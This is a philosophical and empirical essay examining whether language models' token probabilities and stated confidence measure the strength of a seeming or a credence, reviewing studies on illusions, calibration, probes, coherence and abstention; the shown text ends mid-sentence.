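Even if token probability and stated confidence both reflected a single state, that state might not be the strength of a seeming. There are three arguments that it isn't. The first is that strength is a matter of how a seeming feels. The second is that the numbers measure belief, which a seeming can contradict. The third and most skeptical is that a language model may not even have degrees of belief, in which case the numbers measure neither belief nor the strength of a seeming.

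### The feel of truth

Michael Huemer calls seemings "forceful", Tucker calls them "assertive", and William Tolhurst wrote in 1998 that they have "the feel of truth". All three describe what it is like to have a seeming. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, who doubt that such states exist, report the usual view that this felt character comes in degrees, making some seemings stronger than others. If strength is the degree of this felt character, a system that feels nothing can't have strong or weak seemings. Its token probabilities and stated confidence might still predict very well what it will write and how often it will be right.

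McAllister illustrates the feeling with a children's book. Someone reads that a man named Alexander lived long ago and takes it in as part of the story. Then they stop and consider whether he really did, and the same claim now feels true. A model continuing the book might give that sentence a high probability for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. The probability it gives to "yes" when someone asks whether such a man existed is a better candidate, because it at least concerns whether the claim is true. But McAllister is describing a feeling, and a change in a probability is not obviously a change in how anything feels.

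McAllister argues by elimination that the feeling is essential. He rejects the views that seemings are beliefs and that they are inclinations to believe, as well as a newer view that having a seeming is taking oneself to have evidence. Against the newer view, he gives the example of a helium balloon in a parked car, which moves forward when the driver accelerates. Someone can follow the physics and accept that they have strong evidence for this without it seeming true to them. McAllister concludes that seemings are their own kind of mental state, with a claim as their content and a distinctive feel. His rejection of the inclination view is the weakest step, and it also matters most here because a language model could plausibly have inclinations.

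### Seemings as pulls toward belief

Taylor (2015), in *What seemings seem to be*, argues that seemings are plausibly conscious inclinations to form a belief. Ernest Sosa proposed a similar view in 2007, comparing seemings to the pulls people feel in different directions when they weigh a question. On his view, a claim seems true to someone when they feel attracted to assenting to it.

McAllister replies that some inclinations aren't seemings, such as those that come only from wanting a claim to be true. A defender could count only inclinations directed at truth, but McAllister thinks the best way to identify these is to say that they come from the claim's feeling true, so the account would again depend on that feeling. He adds that people explain their inclinations by their seemings, as in "I'm inclined to believe it because it seems true." Taylor answers that they mean their sensations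 are of the sort they usually have when the claim is true. That explanation works for the claim that a white cat is on a couch, but not for the claim that everything is identical to itself, which comes with no sensations.

The sharpest disagreement is over the Müller-Lyer illusion. McAllister says that one line seems longer to him although he has no inclination to believe it. Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux, who defend the inclination view for intuitions, distinguish a competing inclination from a net one. A dieter can have a real inclination to eat cake and a stronger one not to. Similarly, someone looking at the lines might have an inclination to believe that they differ, but their knowledge outweighs it. McAllister objects that being pulled in two directions feels like a battle, and looking at the lines doesn't. But the dieter in his example only barely resists. A mild pull opposed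 by complete certainty might not feel like a battle, so this objection doesn't seem decisive.

Taylor and Sosa both have conscious inclinations in mind, so their accounts don't by themselves give a language model seemings. Without consciousness, only a push toward assent remains. It can be larger or smaller, favor a particular claim, and persist when something else outweighs it. Together, these features meet four of the six conditions on strength. But the push isn't felt, and it is doubtful whether it justifies anything, since McAllister thinks phenomenal conservatism is plausible only if seemings are experiences.

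Token probability doesn't measure even this remainder. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the pushes toward "yes" and "no" add up like this:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = a + b$$

Here *a* is the push from how things appear and *b* the push from everything else the model has learned. If *a* is 3 and *b* is −7, the sum is −4 and the probability of "yes", counting only "yes" and "no", is about 0.018. The probability is the same if *a* is 0 and *b* is −4, even though the claim is then not tempting, whereas in the first case it is very tempting. On the inclination view, *a* is the strength of the seeming, but we can work out only the sum from the output.

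### A test for the difference between seeming and belief

The second argument against the numbers is that the sum is closer to a belief than to a seeming. To someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines, it still strongly seems that they differ in length, but the person's credence that they differ is close to 0. McAllister argues against saying that this person believes both that the lines are equal and that they aren't, because everyone who knows about the illusion would then be irrational just for looking at it.

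Any proposed measure of strength in a model therefore faces the same test as Gemma's internal evaluation. The measure should stay high for a tempting falsehood even after the model has learned that the claim is false and rejects it. It should also be higher for that falsehood than for a control, a rejected falsehood that never tempted the model. Without the control, a measure that stays high for everything would pass.

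String probability and semantic confidence cannot pass this test when the model becomes sure of the right answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.95, the wrong answers must share the remaining 0.05, however tempting one of them is. P(True), stated confidence and internal states don't have this problem, because they can give high values to two incompatible answers. They could still fail simply because they follow what the model believes.

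### Showing illusions to models

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, came closest to running the test. Watanabe made new drawings of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking turned off and on. Some drawings reversed the features that cause the illusion, such as the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines, and others left them out.

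When asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. Watanabe also told the models the truth and then asked how the picture looked, as in "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" The models then gave the illusory answer 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and setting.

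The words "even so" prompt the model to name one of the lines, so those percentages may be too high. Watanabe then counted, among the answers that named a side, how many named the side that the illusion favors. Reversing the fins moves the illusion to the other line, so a model that tended to answer "top" regardless of the fins would score 50%. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking scored 85% on average over illusions of this type, and 100% on the Müller-Lyer lines. Haiku without thinking scored 41% on those lines. When the fins were missing, the models answered that the lines looked the same.

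Sonnet still mostly named the line that the illusion favored even when it was falsely told that the other line was slightly longer. On control drawings, which had no illusion, it agreed with statements of this kind in 84% of the answers that named a side.

The share of repeated answers that name a given line estimates the probability of that answer, so a token probability can pass something like the Müller-Lyer test if the question is about how the lines look. But the models may have learned how people describe these figures. For example, at least 90% of their answers reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure where people don't see one. Watanabe says that the data can't distinguish an appearance from a learned description. The scores also show the direction of an illusion, not its strength. In people, the size of the Müller-Lyer illusion depends on the length and angle of the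 fins, and Watanabe's published code can vary both. If a model's answers changed with the fins as people's do, that would be better evidence of something like strength.

### Before and after reasoning

The closest thing to an illusion for claims in words may be a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

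*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats the 10-cent answer as a fast, high-probability pattern and the 5-cent answer as the product of longer step-by-step reasoning. It explains the conflict people often feel, even when they get the puzzle wrong, as probability spread over incompatible answers. This suggests the best reply to the argument from belief, which is that a model's probability before it reasons is the pull of the answer, and only its probability afterwards is its belief. On this reply, the sum of *a* and *b* would be mostly *a* at the start, because the model hasn't yet used the rest of what it knows.

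Some base models behave this way. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested two models on 200 variants of each puzzle over the course of their training. The smaller, OLMo3-7B, mostly stuck with the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball puzzle, while OLMo3-32B, after enough training, switched back and forth between the tempting and correct answers.

The wrong answers to these puzzles may not tempt more recent chatbots at all. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) had models imitate people taking such tests, and on one test Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer a third of the time. Turning reasoning off removed most of these errors in both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It should have produced more of them if reasoning corrects a tempting first answer. Perhaps the models had the right answer immediately and used their reasoning to work out how the person would go wrong. A good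 test would need falsehoods that tempt the model itself.

Other studies follow a model's answers while it reasons. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and forced the model to answer. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions, so most of the time there was no rejected first answer to study. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked the probabilities of all the answers by sampling many continuations from each point. In their main illustration, the answer 12 dominates at first, then loses its probability to 18. This looks like a change of belief, but it doesn't show whether 12 still has some appeal, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

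Stated confidence before and after reasoning isn't easy to compare either. As *CALIBER* explains, confidence stated before reasoning is about whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated afterward is about the answer it gave, so a fall from 80% to 30% wouldn't show that any one claim had come to seem less true. Reasoning can also raise a token probability without providing better evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked vision-language models to reason and answer again with their earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability of their answers rose almost to 1, though the answers were no more accurate.

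A rejected answer may survive inside a model. *CoRect* (2026) converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, and found that in over 56% of the errors it studied, the right answer was present internally before the final output dropped it. This is the reverse of the Müller-Lyer case, since the model's output was wrong and the suppressed answer was right. A more useful experiment would test whether a common misconception stays strong in the middle layers while the model correctly denies it, but nobody seems to have done this. Even if the misconception were strong there and gone by the last layer, it might only be an early stage in working out the belief, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

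So the argument from belief applies to both numbers as researchers usually interpret them. A defender can still use them as a rough guide to how strongly something seems true in ordinary cases, where nothing conflicts with how things seem and people mostly believe what seems true. But a model with beliefs and no seemings could produce the same numbers in those cases.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

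Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that even the claim about belief is justified. The first of their three claims is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. These researchers aren't just describing the next token, because they attribute to the model confidence in claims about the world. They also want more than a useful number, since many of them want models to be honest and worry that a model could imitate a well-calibrated person without being well calibrated itself.

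Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside models' reports, because models learn to imitate human language and would talk about confidence whether or not they had credences. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) later critically examined debunking arguments against AI mentality. Credences might be the best explanation of some abilities, such as finding a way around a space described in text, but learned patterns in language might explain them too. Probes can recover from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but Keeling and Street reply that this would be possible even if the activations encoded desires that happened to line up with the truth. None of this depends on the argument about feeling, since they allow that a system could have credences without conscious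 experience.

The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. A stated figure is one random draw from several the model might have written. Repeating the question helps, but the spread of answers then depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature (the number that divides the logits). Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, is a reasonable choice, but they still want an account of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

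They also consider reading credence from the probability of "yes" and arrive at the same formula as the Minimal Assent Connection. They object that the formula leaves out words like "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the claim as much as "yes" does. Suppose "yes" gets 0.70, "no" 0.05 and "probably" 0.12. The formula gives 0.93. Counting "probably" as full agreement gives 0.94, and splitting it evenly between agreement and disagreement gives 0.87. The choice doesn't matter much here, but it would if most of the probability were on "probably". The other objection seems more serious. Two questions that mean the same thing can give different probabilities, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use.

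A careful researcher can avoid the practical objections about randomness and temperature by reading the logits directly. But there would still be no reason to think that the number measures a credence, and such a reason would probably have to come from studying the model's internals.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what such an internal state would have to be like. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track which claims are true because this helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an open question, and they propose four standards for answering it, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

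*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on simple statements of fact. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

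*Coherence* requires degrees of belief to follow the rules of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This isn't enough either, because a probe that looks for coherence might instead find whether most Westerners believe a claim, since their beliefs are also fairly coherent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a similar worry, that a probe may pick up the truth as judged from a perspective other than the model's own.

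*Uniformity* requires a model to represent truth internally in the same way across different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal direction representing truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent direction in some models but not others, and reported that having one is closely related to a model's capability. Models may therefore meet this standard more easily as they improve.

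*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, as people rely on beliefs. If a model recommends an umbrella for the rain, and changing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a state that may not meet this standard. A probe recognized faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong answers and 4.87 on right ones. Copying activations from correct reasoning into faulty reasoning didn't repair the reasoning and made the output incoherent. The paper concludes that the signal reveals errors without affecting what the model does. The intervention is too crude to establish this, but it also gives no evidence of use.

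A probe's score also depends on how researchers train the probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026), a probe for correctness missed 81% of the failures in which a single step had made the attempt unrecoverable, but only 47% of those in which another attempt would have succeeded. A probe with a different training design, using the same activations, missed more of the second kind than the first. To treat a probe's score as how strongly something seems true to the model, we would need to know which probe's ordering reflects the model.

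A defender of the numbers can rightly answer that the strength of a seeming needn't be a credence, so a model without credences might still have seemings. But Herrmann and Levinstein's standards would then need changing to test for seemings. Requiring accuracy would mean that the state gives common misconceptions a low value, even if they seem true to the model. Requiring full coherence would rule out high values for two claims that contradict each other, although both can seem true to a person. The state should still stay the same when the wording changes, work across subjects, and have some influence on whether the model assents. A probe for seemings would also need training examples in which the model rejects a claim that still seems true to it, and nobody yet has a reliable way of finding such examples for claims expressed in words.

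## How far the two numbers disagree and whether either attaches to the claim

What seems true to a person is a claim, which can be worded in different ways. A measure of how strongly a claim seems true should therefore give the same value to two wordings of one answer, and to one answer given after two prompts that ask the same question. Researchers have mostly tested how well token probabilities and stated confidence predict whether an answer is right, rather than whether they stay the same across wordings.

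### Three comparisons with three winners

Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they compared it with. In 2024, Shiyu Ni and colleagues found that token probability worked better than stated confidence on less common questions, and Miao Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers also worked better than stated confidence. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) describes Tian's result as applying to highly capable models trained to follow instructions. Post-training tends to distort the token probabilities of these models.

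The three results are compatible because the teams compared stated confidence with different things. *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, by Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang, reviews the methods of twelve such studies. Tian's team had no access to token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often each one came up. Xiong's team also used repeated answers. Only Ni's team read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, after a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain.

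Newer results are just as mixed. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, gave GPT-4.1 a thousand hard factual questions. The probability of the model's answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.800. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.644, and stated confidence had 0.632 when the model had to list ten guesses with a probability for each. On easier trivia, P(True) had a higher AUROC than the answer's probability in Llama 3.2 3B (0.826 to 0.764) but a lower one in Gemma 3 4B (0.702 to 0.790).

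The two numbers can also favor different answers to the same question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin took ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and compared the one Qwen3 8B was most likely to write with the one it was most likely to accept as correct. The two matched on only 592 questions. On the other 408, which answer seems truest depends on whether a claim's strength is the probability of writing it or of accepting it.

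### One answer after several prompts

Kim and Kang tested five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions (trivia, science, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), for 20 combinations. Each model gave a short guess and stated the probability that it was right. To compare the numbers fairly, Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on whether the guess was correct fixed. They then placed the same guess after different prompts and measured its token probability after each one, corrected for length.

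| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| A request for a short guess, the question and "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and its probability, the question and "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence did not change, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. It ranked the answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse than token probability did after the original prompt. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes unlikely to be due to chance. There were also 8 changes when the measures were compared by ECE instead of AUROC.

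The average ECE of the token scores hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and all too high on average after the original prompt. The original prompt gave better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

The change in AUROC matters more for seemings, because a change of scale can't produce it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a new prompt that changed every score by the same increasing function would keep that order. For example, if two right answers score 0.10 and 0.20 and a wrong one scores 0.15, AUROC is 0.5, because only one of the right answers scores higher than the wrong one. If the right answers rise to 0.70 and 0.90 and the wrong one to 0.80, AUROC is still 0.5. It would increase only if the lower-scoring right answer at least tied with the wrong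 one.

So the prompt changed the order of the answers. This is a problem for the fallback position that post-trained models' token probabilities have a distorted scale but still rank answers roughly by how strongly they seem true. Different prompts can rank the same answers differently, so a defender of this position needs a reason to prefer one ranking. It isn't enough that one ranking best predicts correctness, because a false claim can seem strongly true.

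### Why the order changed

Most of the improvement in ranking came from asking for a short guess. Asking for a probability as well made almost no difference (a change of -0.002 in AUROC when the answer followed "Guess:"). This is probably because a chatbot given a bare question tends to open with a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The probability that its reply starts with "Canberra" then depends partly on how likely it is to be brief, which may vary between questions for reasons unrelated to the answer.

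The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When every prompt required the models to answer with a letter, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never changed which measure did better. Increasing model size doesn't seem to reduce the shift, which was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters.

It was smaller in base models, where the original prompt improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 combinations. This slightly favors token probability, since the strongest evidence for it comes from base models. But three of the five base models failed to follow the requested format so often that Kim and Kang could use only 12% to 37% of their answers.

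Selection can also raise token scores, because a model that always picks the most probable token will tend to give its answer a high score after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of guesses, which the same models wrote when asked only for a guess. The two sets scored almost the same after the bare question, but the guesses written after the original prompt scored 0.187 higher when scored after that prompt. A high token score may therefore partly reflect that the model chose that wording.

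### Wordings that compete

Two wordings of an answer compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. The probabilities of all complete answers add up to 1, so if "UK" gets 0.83, then "Britain" and "the United Kingdom" must share the remaining 0.17 with every wrong answer. This lowers the probability of each wording when a claim has many natural ones. For example, a model might be 96% sure that an event happened in 1969 and 96% sure that it happened in the United Kingdom. If "1969" is the only way to write the year, it can get 0.96. Four equally likely names for the country would get 0.24 each, although one claim may seem no truer than the other.

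The effect can be large. In Kim and Kang's data, a model's correct guesses had an average token score of 0.833 after the original prompt. The dataset's own version of the right answer scored 0.460 on the same questions, even though the two versions were sometimes identical.

Semantic confidence adds up the different wordings of an answer, which fixes this for answers but not for questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters by sampling 16 answers to each of the differently worded versions of the same question. The agreement among its answers changed by 0.163 on average between versions. Some of that is sampling noise. If a model gives its main answer half the time, two sets of 16 samples will differ by about 0.14 on average even when the question is the same. In nine other models,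 the average gap between versions ranged from 0.252 to 0.677, and sampling noise is too small to explain the larger figures.

Stated confidence and P(True) looked much steadier in the Qwen model, changing by only about 0.025 when the wording changed. But both were nearly always close to the maximum, and a number that is always high will stay steady under rewording even if it doesn't depend on the claim. To measure how strongly a claim seems true, the number also has to differ between claims.

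### Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

Stated confidence has an advantage here because a model can rate any answer, in any wording, without that answer competing with the others. Kim and Kang used this by replacing the model's guess with answers of their own and having the model write only the probability.

The trivia dataset lists several acceptable forms of each answer. The main form got 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, and 0.152 more where the two differed. Replacing the main form with a plausible wrong answer lowered confidence by only 0.074, so the form of a right answer affected confidence more than whether the answer was right. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form, the wrong answers got 0.019 more confidence than the right ones.

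Across all four sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 0.056 higher for right answers than for plausible wrong ones. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. The models gave lower confidence to answers that made no sense because they were taken from other questions, averaging 0.183.

Part of the spelling effect is excusable. Someone who has never heard that John Wayne was born Marion Morrison may find it obvious that John Wayne starred in *Stagecoach* but not that Marion Morrison did. Philosophers disagree about whether these are one claim or two, but they strike that person differently. The alternative forms may have been similarly unfamiliar to the models, since they matched the models' own right answers in only 18% of cases, against 77% for the main forms. When a model's right answer differed from the main form only in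 wording, the model gave both about the same confidence (a difference of 0.005). Stated confidence therefore seems fairly stable across the wordings a model would use itself.

The weak effect of truth on confidence is a more serious problem. The models gave high confidence to wrong answers that other models had written (0.761 on average), which suggests that they give high confidence to almost any answer of the right kind. They also gave their own wrong answers about as much confidence as the right ones, but one would expect that if those answers seemed true to them, as plausible wrong answers can.

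Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, reach a stronger conclusion, that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer they recorded the probability of every confidence rating the model might write next, then compared these distributions in pairs. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions:

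$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

Most pairs had a divergence close to 0. Seo and colleagues also count any pair up to 0.1 as similar, which is generous. Suppose a model rates one answer 9 out of 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and another answer 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The average ratings are 8.1 and 5.4, but the divergence is only about 0.06. The cluster near 0 is therefore better evidence of similarity than the share of pairs under the threshold.

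They then trained the models to give different ratings to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. On new trivia questions, Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774. On MMLU, which the training didn't cover, it rose from 0.501 to 0.659. This supports their diagnosis, since making the ratings depend more on the answer also made them more informative.

This can be consistent with the work of Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings fell to the bottom of the scale when the researchers hid the answer. A model's rating can depend on seeing an answer without depending much on which answer it is. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes something similar: a small set of components that raises stated confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Gemma 3 27B is also larger and newer than the models Seo and colleagues tested,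 and its ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented identically worded answers as either the model's own or the user's, and the models were generally more confident in those presented as their own. For some wrong answers, confidence was near 0 when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model, so the number did not depend on the claim alone.

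The rating also depends on how the user asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requests for a "probability", a "confidence" and a "certainty" on several scales, and found that stated confidence was not very robust to the choice of term and scale, though larger models were more stable. The rating can also change when the user repeats the same request. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), repeated ratings from a Claude model had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

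### Gaps on hard questions

If stated confidence barely depends on the answer, it will be furthest from accuracy when most answers are wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found this pattern in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of small models. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, their five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities for the same questions.

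| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On four easier tests, neither number was consistently better calibrated. All five models have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence of how large the gaps are in leading models.

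Both numbers were also sensitive to choices unrelated to the claims. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated token probability with and without rescaling it over the valid answers, and the choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral's ECE was 0.891 without rescaling and 0.066 with it. One rewording of the prompt for stated confidence made Mistral almost stop giving readable numbers, and only 0.2% of its replies contained one on a test about the sentiment of film reviews.

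### Whether the numbers add up

If the numbers were credences, they would also have to be consistent across claims. For example, a coherent person's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Researchers often calculate P(True) by dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This makes the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1 automatically, so testing for consistency requires asking about the claim and its negation in separate prompts. A model that states 95% for everything fails this test because its answers total 190%, though a model that states 50% for everything passes.

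Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used more demanding tests. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One of the rules they checked was

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

On average, the models' figures gave a total above 0, as people's do. The totals were nearly correct for rules with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, and the errors grew with the surplus of plus terms. Larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

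Zhu and Griffiths favor an explanation that psychologists developed for people. Someone has a coherent underlying probability *θ* for an event. To report it, they draw *N* mental samples and combine them with a prior of strength *β*, which pulls the report toward one half. The average report is then

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With *N* at 10 and *β* at 1, a claim with an underlying probability of 0.7 gets an average report of 0.667 and its negation gets 0.333, which still add up to 1. But the rule above gives 0.083 instead of 0, and the reports for ten rival answers that cover every possibility would add up to 1.67 instead of 1. Passing the negation test is therefore weak evidence of coherence. Incoherent reports also don't show that the state behind them is incoherent.

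Totals in language models can be much larger than this explanation suggests. When Matta and colleagues added up their Qwen model's stated confidence in each of the different answers it gave to a question, the total differed from 1 by 5.06 on average. For P(True), the average difference was 4.13. Most of the individual values were near 1, so a pull toward one half can't explain these differences.

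Matta and colleagues also report a violation of coherence in sample agreement that may not be one. Some of their questions have two parts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. On 31% of these, the model's answers agreed with each other more on the full question than on the second part with the first answer filled in. They treat this as incoherent because the second question should be easier. But someone who thinks the director was one of two Americans can be 95% confident that the director was born in the United States, then drop to 50% on learning that it was a third person they know nothing about. Their credences are coherent because the name was new information.

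Other measurements show smaller failures. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether models' probabilities for single statements were consistent with their conditional probabilities. At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly consistent, but the typical correction needed was only 1.5 percentage points for statements about where cities are, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for definitions of words.

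All of this counts against taking the numbers literally as credences, but it counts less against taking them as measures of how strongly something seems true, since two incompatible claims can both seem true. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) gives the example of a model that states 100% for one answer and then, on a second try, 95% for a rival answer. Both numbers could in principle be right about how strongly each answer seems true.

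Wang and Stengel-Eskin's explanation of the high totals makes that harder to believe in many cases. They think a model with little information about a topic tends to rate whatever claim the prompt contains as likely. In their example, a model with no information about who Kang Ji-hwan is assigns 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note that this may not be strictly irrational, because the mention of a date is some evidence for it. But neither date would seem true to a person who had never heard of him.

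One approach is to model the stated figure as an underlying confidence multiplied by a bias that is the same for all rival answers to a question. Dividing each answer's figure by the sum of the figures for all the answers removes the bias. If there are only two answers and each gets 60%, both become 50%. In GPT-4.1, this raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.644 to 0.729, which suggests that part of the original figure reflected a general readiness to agree rather than anything about the particular claim. But division isn't a good way to measure how strongly a claim seems true, because it would also lower the figure for a claim whose rival seems true just as strongly.

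### How much human inconsistency excuses

People's intuitions also shift with framing; for example, a statement seems truer in high-contrast type. Zhu and Griffiths note that people give different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, with the most variation near 50%. A defender of either number can argue that we still say things seem true to people more or less strongly, so similar instability shouldn't rule this out for a model.

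This reply is good only when the framing changes how true a claim seems. If clear type makes a claim seem truer to someone, a good measure should go up. But framing can also change only how someone answers. A person told to be brief will say "Canberra" instead of "I think it's Canberra", and nobody would conclude that the claim now seems five times as true to them. The largest shift in Kim and Kang's token scores looks like a change in how the question is answered, so human inconsistency is a weak defense of it.

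Stated confidence could shift with a name or a suggestion and still measure how true a claim seems, because people's judgments shift too. An unfamiliar name could make a claim seem less true to a person, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin mention that people, especially young children, alter their memories to match what others suggest. Whether these effects are a problem depends on how large they are compared with the differences between claims. A shift of 0.114 from a change of spelling would be tolerable if obvious truths and tempting falsehoods differed by 0.5 from claims that don't seem true at all. It is a serious problem when replacing a right answer with another model's wrong one changes the figure by only 0.074.

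If a change in framing alters a single state behind the numbers, they should shift together. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o passages that reached the right answer only by a guess or a vague memory. Token probability and sample agreement rose slightly, while stated confidence did not change significantly. In Matta and colleagues' tests of rewording, sample agreement varied more than stated confidence in Gemma 3n (0.677 versus 0.123), but less in Llama 3.2 3B (0.280 versus 0.545).

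These comparisons are rough because they don't show whether the two numbers rose and fell on the same questions. A better experiment would reword each question several times without changing the answer, and record the probability of "yes" and the stated confidence for each version. If the two rose and fell together, the wording would probably be changing how strongly the claim seems true to the model, as it sometimes does in people. If they moved independently, at least one would be responding to something other than how strongly the claim seems true.

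## Whether confidence guides what a model does

People who find a claim obvious will usually assert it, bet on it and keep believing it when criticized. They are quicker to say "I don't know" when a claim seems only faintly true. A measure of how strongly something seems true to a language model should therefore predict when the model answers, declines to answer or changes its answer. The internal state being measured should also help cause those decisions.

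### Answering or abstaining

The most thorough test is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Dharshan Kumaran, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They gave 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

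In Phase 1, before the models could abstain, the researchers recorded the token probability of each model's chosen option, adjusted by a temperature fitted to 1,000 other questions. They also showed each model its answer in a separate prompt and asked it to state its confidence.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o, which had been right 63.7% of the time in Phase 1, now abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right. The researchers described its decisions with a logistic equation:

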